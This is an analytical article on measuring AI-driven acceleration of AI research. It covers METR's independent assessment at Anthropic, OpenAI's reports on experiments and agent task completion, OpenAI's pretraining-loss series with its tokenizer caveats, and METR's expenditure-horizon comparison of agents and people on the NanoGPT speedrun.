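METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between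 March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic earlier reported 1.7 without the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

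Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Todd had raised a similar possibility about Anthropic's earlier Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that the company had been behind the trend and may have caught up. In that case, some of the acceleration would be a one-time gain.

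Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have increased its training compute unusually quickly for Mythos. METR, which had access to compute data, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. If that is right, something else must have caused it, and better training recipes are an obvious candidate.

METR also saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public can't use those data to calculate a rate. A rough calculation shows how large the change could be. It assumes that Anthropic's training compute grew 5-fold a year throughout, that its efficiency at first grew 3-fold a year, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute therefore grew 15-fold a year at first. If the index later rose 1.9 times as fast, effective compute grew by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 172, a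 year. Dividing by the 5-fold growth in training compute leaves an efficiency gain of about 34-fold a year.

| Growth of the index, relative to the earlier rate | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3-fold |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 9-fold |
| 1.5 (bottom of the interval) | 12-fold |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 34-fold |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 390-fold |

Training efficiency alone is unlikely to explain the higher figures. Scores can also rise because models use more compute to answer or are trained on tasks similar to the benchmarks. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

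### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was making two years of progress in one, AI would have supplied about 0.8 of the extra year. METR considered this estimate very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and that fully autonomous work contributed less. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

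The amount of code merged is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents had therefore more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of the new code was as useful as a line of the old.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, they could complete only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore implies that other work also became faster, that researchers found ways to use code in place of it, or that some of the extra code is worth less. A reader of Kwa's note described the third possibility in product development, where writing code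 faster lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This assessment is relevant to the dispute over whether AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. METR was not confident in it, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

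### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this evidence but not what the evidence was. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information that METR wanted because it decided the information was too sensitive to share.

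Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

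The confidential evidence mattered in at least one case. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

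An outside reviewer helps protect against a company choosing only flattering figures. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff also hadn't expected to find much acceleration. But nobody else can test whether the redacted data support 80% more strongly than, say, 40%, and METR itself thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

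### Experiments and agents at OpenAI

OpenAI twice published figures about its own research, without comparable outside review. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year, reaching its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly, so the agents may not have been the main cause.

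OpenAI didn't report the size of these experiments either. August was unusual because new security rules restricted work on its Astra model and researchers moved some of their reinforcement learning compute to other models. If they ran more small experiments and fewer large ones, the number of experiments could have risen without the researchers learning more.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18. It estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents. The results varied greatly between types of task.

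| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents were thus much better at watching an experiment than at starting one. They can still save a developer a lot of time, because someone has to notice when one of hundreds of small runs fails.

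OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents raise output if labour and compute combine as in the σ = 1 case of Whitfill and Wu's model, with compute counting for two-thirds. A team that lost 30% of its compute would then keep 79% of its output, so agents worth that loss must raise output about 1.27-fold. The headcount answer implies a 1.19-fold increase.

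Even if output fell in full proportion to whatever the team gave up, the answers would imply increases of only 1.43-fold and 1.67-fold, far below the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The companies, models and questions all differ. People probably answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues or chips, though the OpenAI trade was hypothetical too.

### Who supplied the ideas

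An agent that launches runs or fixes bugs adds research labour, but one that thinks of a better recipe could have a much larger effect. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), this had begun to change by the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

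Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are a few researchers' recollections of successful ideas, so they don't show how many bad suggestions the agents made or how long people would have taken to find the good ones. Several researchers thought agents lacked research judgement. One thought people still had the advantage in choosing ideas but had no confidence that it would last.

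### Whether OpenAI's models improved as quickly

OpenAI's frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models had improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of the two rates is 1.17, far below METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and closer to METR's 1.4 for all developers.

The baselines are different, though. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past from March 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that capabilities sped up around the arrival of those models on three of the four measures it tested, so Epoch's rate of 14 points a year since late 2024 probably describes a period when progress was already fast. If the earlier baseline had been 10 points a year, for example, OpenAI's 16.4 would be 1.64 times as fast. Anthropic could also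 have sped up more than OpenAI, or started from further behind.

Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's task data to argue that forecasters overestimate what agents can do in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict. The slower growth could reflect weaker agents, harder tasks or both, because OpenAI's tasks were messier than benchmark problems and researchers may delegate harder tasks as models improve.

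### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and extra computation at answer time. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released a more specific measure, the loss of 13 OpenAI base models (models before post-training), starting with GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training.

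GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and fell sharply in the models that followed. Pachocki wrote that by the time the loss reached about 0.76, a model was producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

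This is good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, at least at predicting the company's code. But it doesn't show that training efficiency improved at seven times the earlier rate, or even that it improved faster than before. A developer can lower the loss with a better recipe, more compute or both, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute for each model.

Converting a fall in loss into effective compute also requires the irreducible loss E, which Pachocki said OpenAI doesn't know for this text. The table converts the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 using the scaling law L = E + K/Cᵍ, assuming g is 0.15, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The true exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

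| Irreducible loss E | Rise in effective compute | Efficiency gain if actual compute rose 3-fold | Efficiency gain if actual compute rose 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.9-fold | 1.6-fold | None (0.5) |
| 0.4 | 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 82-fold | 27-fold | 8.2-fold |

The flat period is just as ambiguous, because OpenAI may have made little progress in pretraining or may have used better recipes to reach the same loss with smaller models that cost less to run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as a sign that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. That fits the large rise in capabilities over the same period, but it doesn't rule out better pretraining recipes.

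The most useful comparison would be between two models with the same loss, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 come close to that. If OpenAI disclosed the compute for both, the ratio would approximate the compute-equivalent gain between their recipes, without requiring a value for E.

Pachocki attributed the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. For Anthropic, METR considers AI the main cause and rules out faster compute growth. Both explanations can be true, because they concern different companies and measures. Pretraining loss leaves out any speedup in post-training, and OpenAI could now be seeing results from research that began years ago. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

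### Tokenizers and the test text

A change of tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the loss series. OpenAI used a new tokenizer from GPT-4o onwards, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company may not have corrected for the switch. For example, if one tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 300 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.91, the total loss is 273. If another tokenizer cuts the same code into 270 longer tokens and the total stays at 273, the average rises to 1.01, which makes the model appear worse even though it predicts the code equally well.

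If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change in tokenizer, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide real progress. The change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Pachocki explained that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Adding more code like OpenAI's to a newer model's training data could likewise lower its loss on this test by more than its improvement in general ability would explain.

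With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a partial check on the scale, because it shows that another developer can run the test and get a comparable number. But the test text is not public, and Microsoft's result can't verify the losses OpenAI reported for its own older models.

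### What agents achieve for a given budget

In July, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a more direct way to compare agents with human researchers. An agent and a person get the same budget to improve a training recipe, which must cover experiments as well as labour or model use. Agents tend to do better with small budgets and people with large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they achieve the same improvement.

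In this invented example, people achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,500 spent, while the agent finds some easy improvements and then finds no more.

| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, but a sensible developer would switch to people sooner. The first $1,000 spent on the agent yields a 0.8% improvement that would have cost $2,000 in human work. The next $1,500 yields only another 0.2%, while spending it on people would yield 0.6%. Restarting the agent wouldn't help much if it can find only certain kinds of improvement and has already found most of them.

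METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun's contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and started six agents from an existing record. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2%.

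The human cost is a rough estimate that could be much too high or too low, though METR expects comparisons between models to be less sensitive to it. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a cheaper set-up wouldn't change the horizons dramatically or allow much larger improvements. Outsiders can't tell whether the results reflect practice on this contest, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on it.

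Unlike the companies' internal figures, this kind of test uses a public recipe with a clear measure of success, and other researchers can repeat it. The low horizons are consistent with METR's later finding at Anthropic. METR tested agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and a person with an agent may achieve more than either would separately. The agents were also older than GPT-6 Astra. If later agents match people at every budget, there will be no crossing point and the horizon will stop being a useful measure.

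An agent in the speedrun can also test an idea by training a model in under two minutes. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to test a pretraining change in a frontier model. An agent could therefore have a high expenditure horizon on NanoGPT and still be poor at choosing changes that help a model thousands of times larger.
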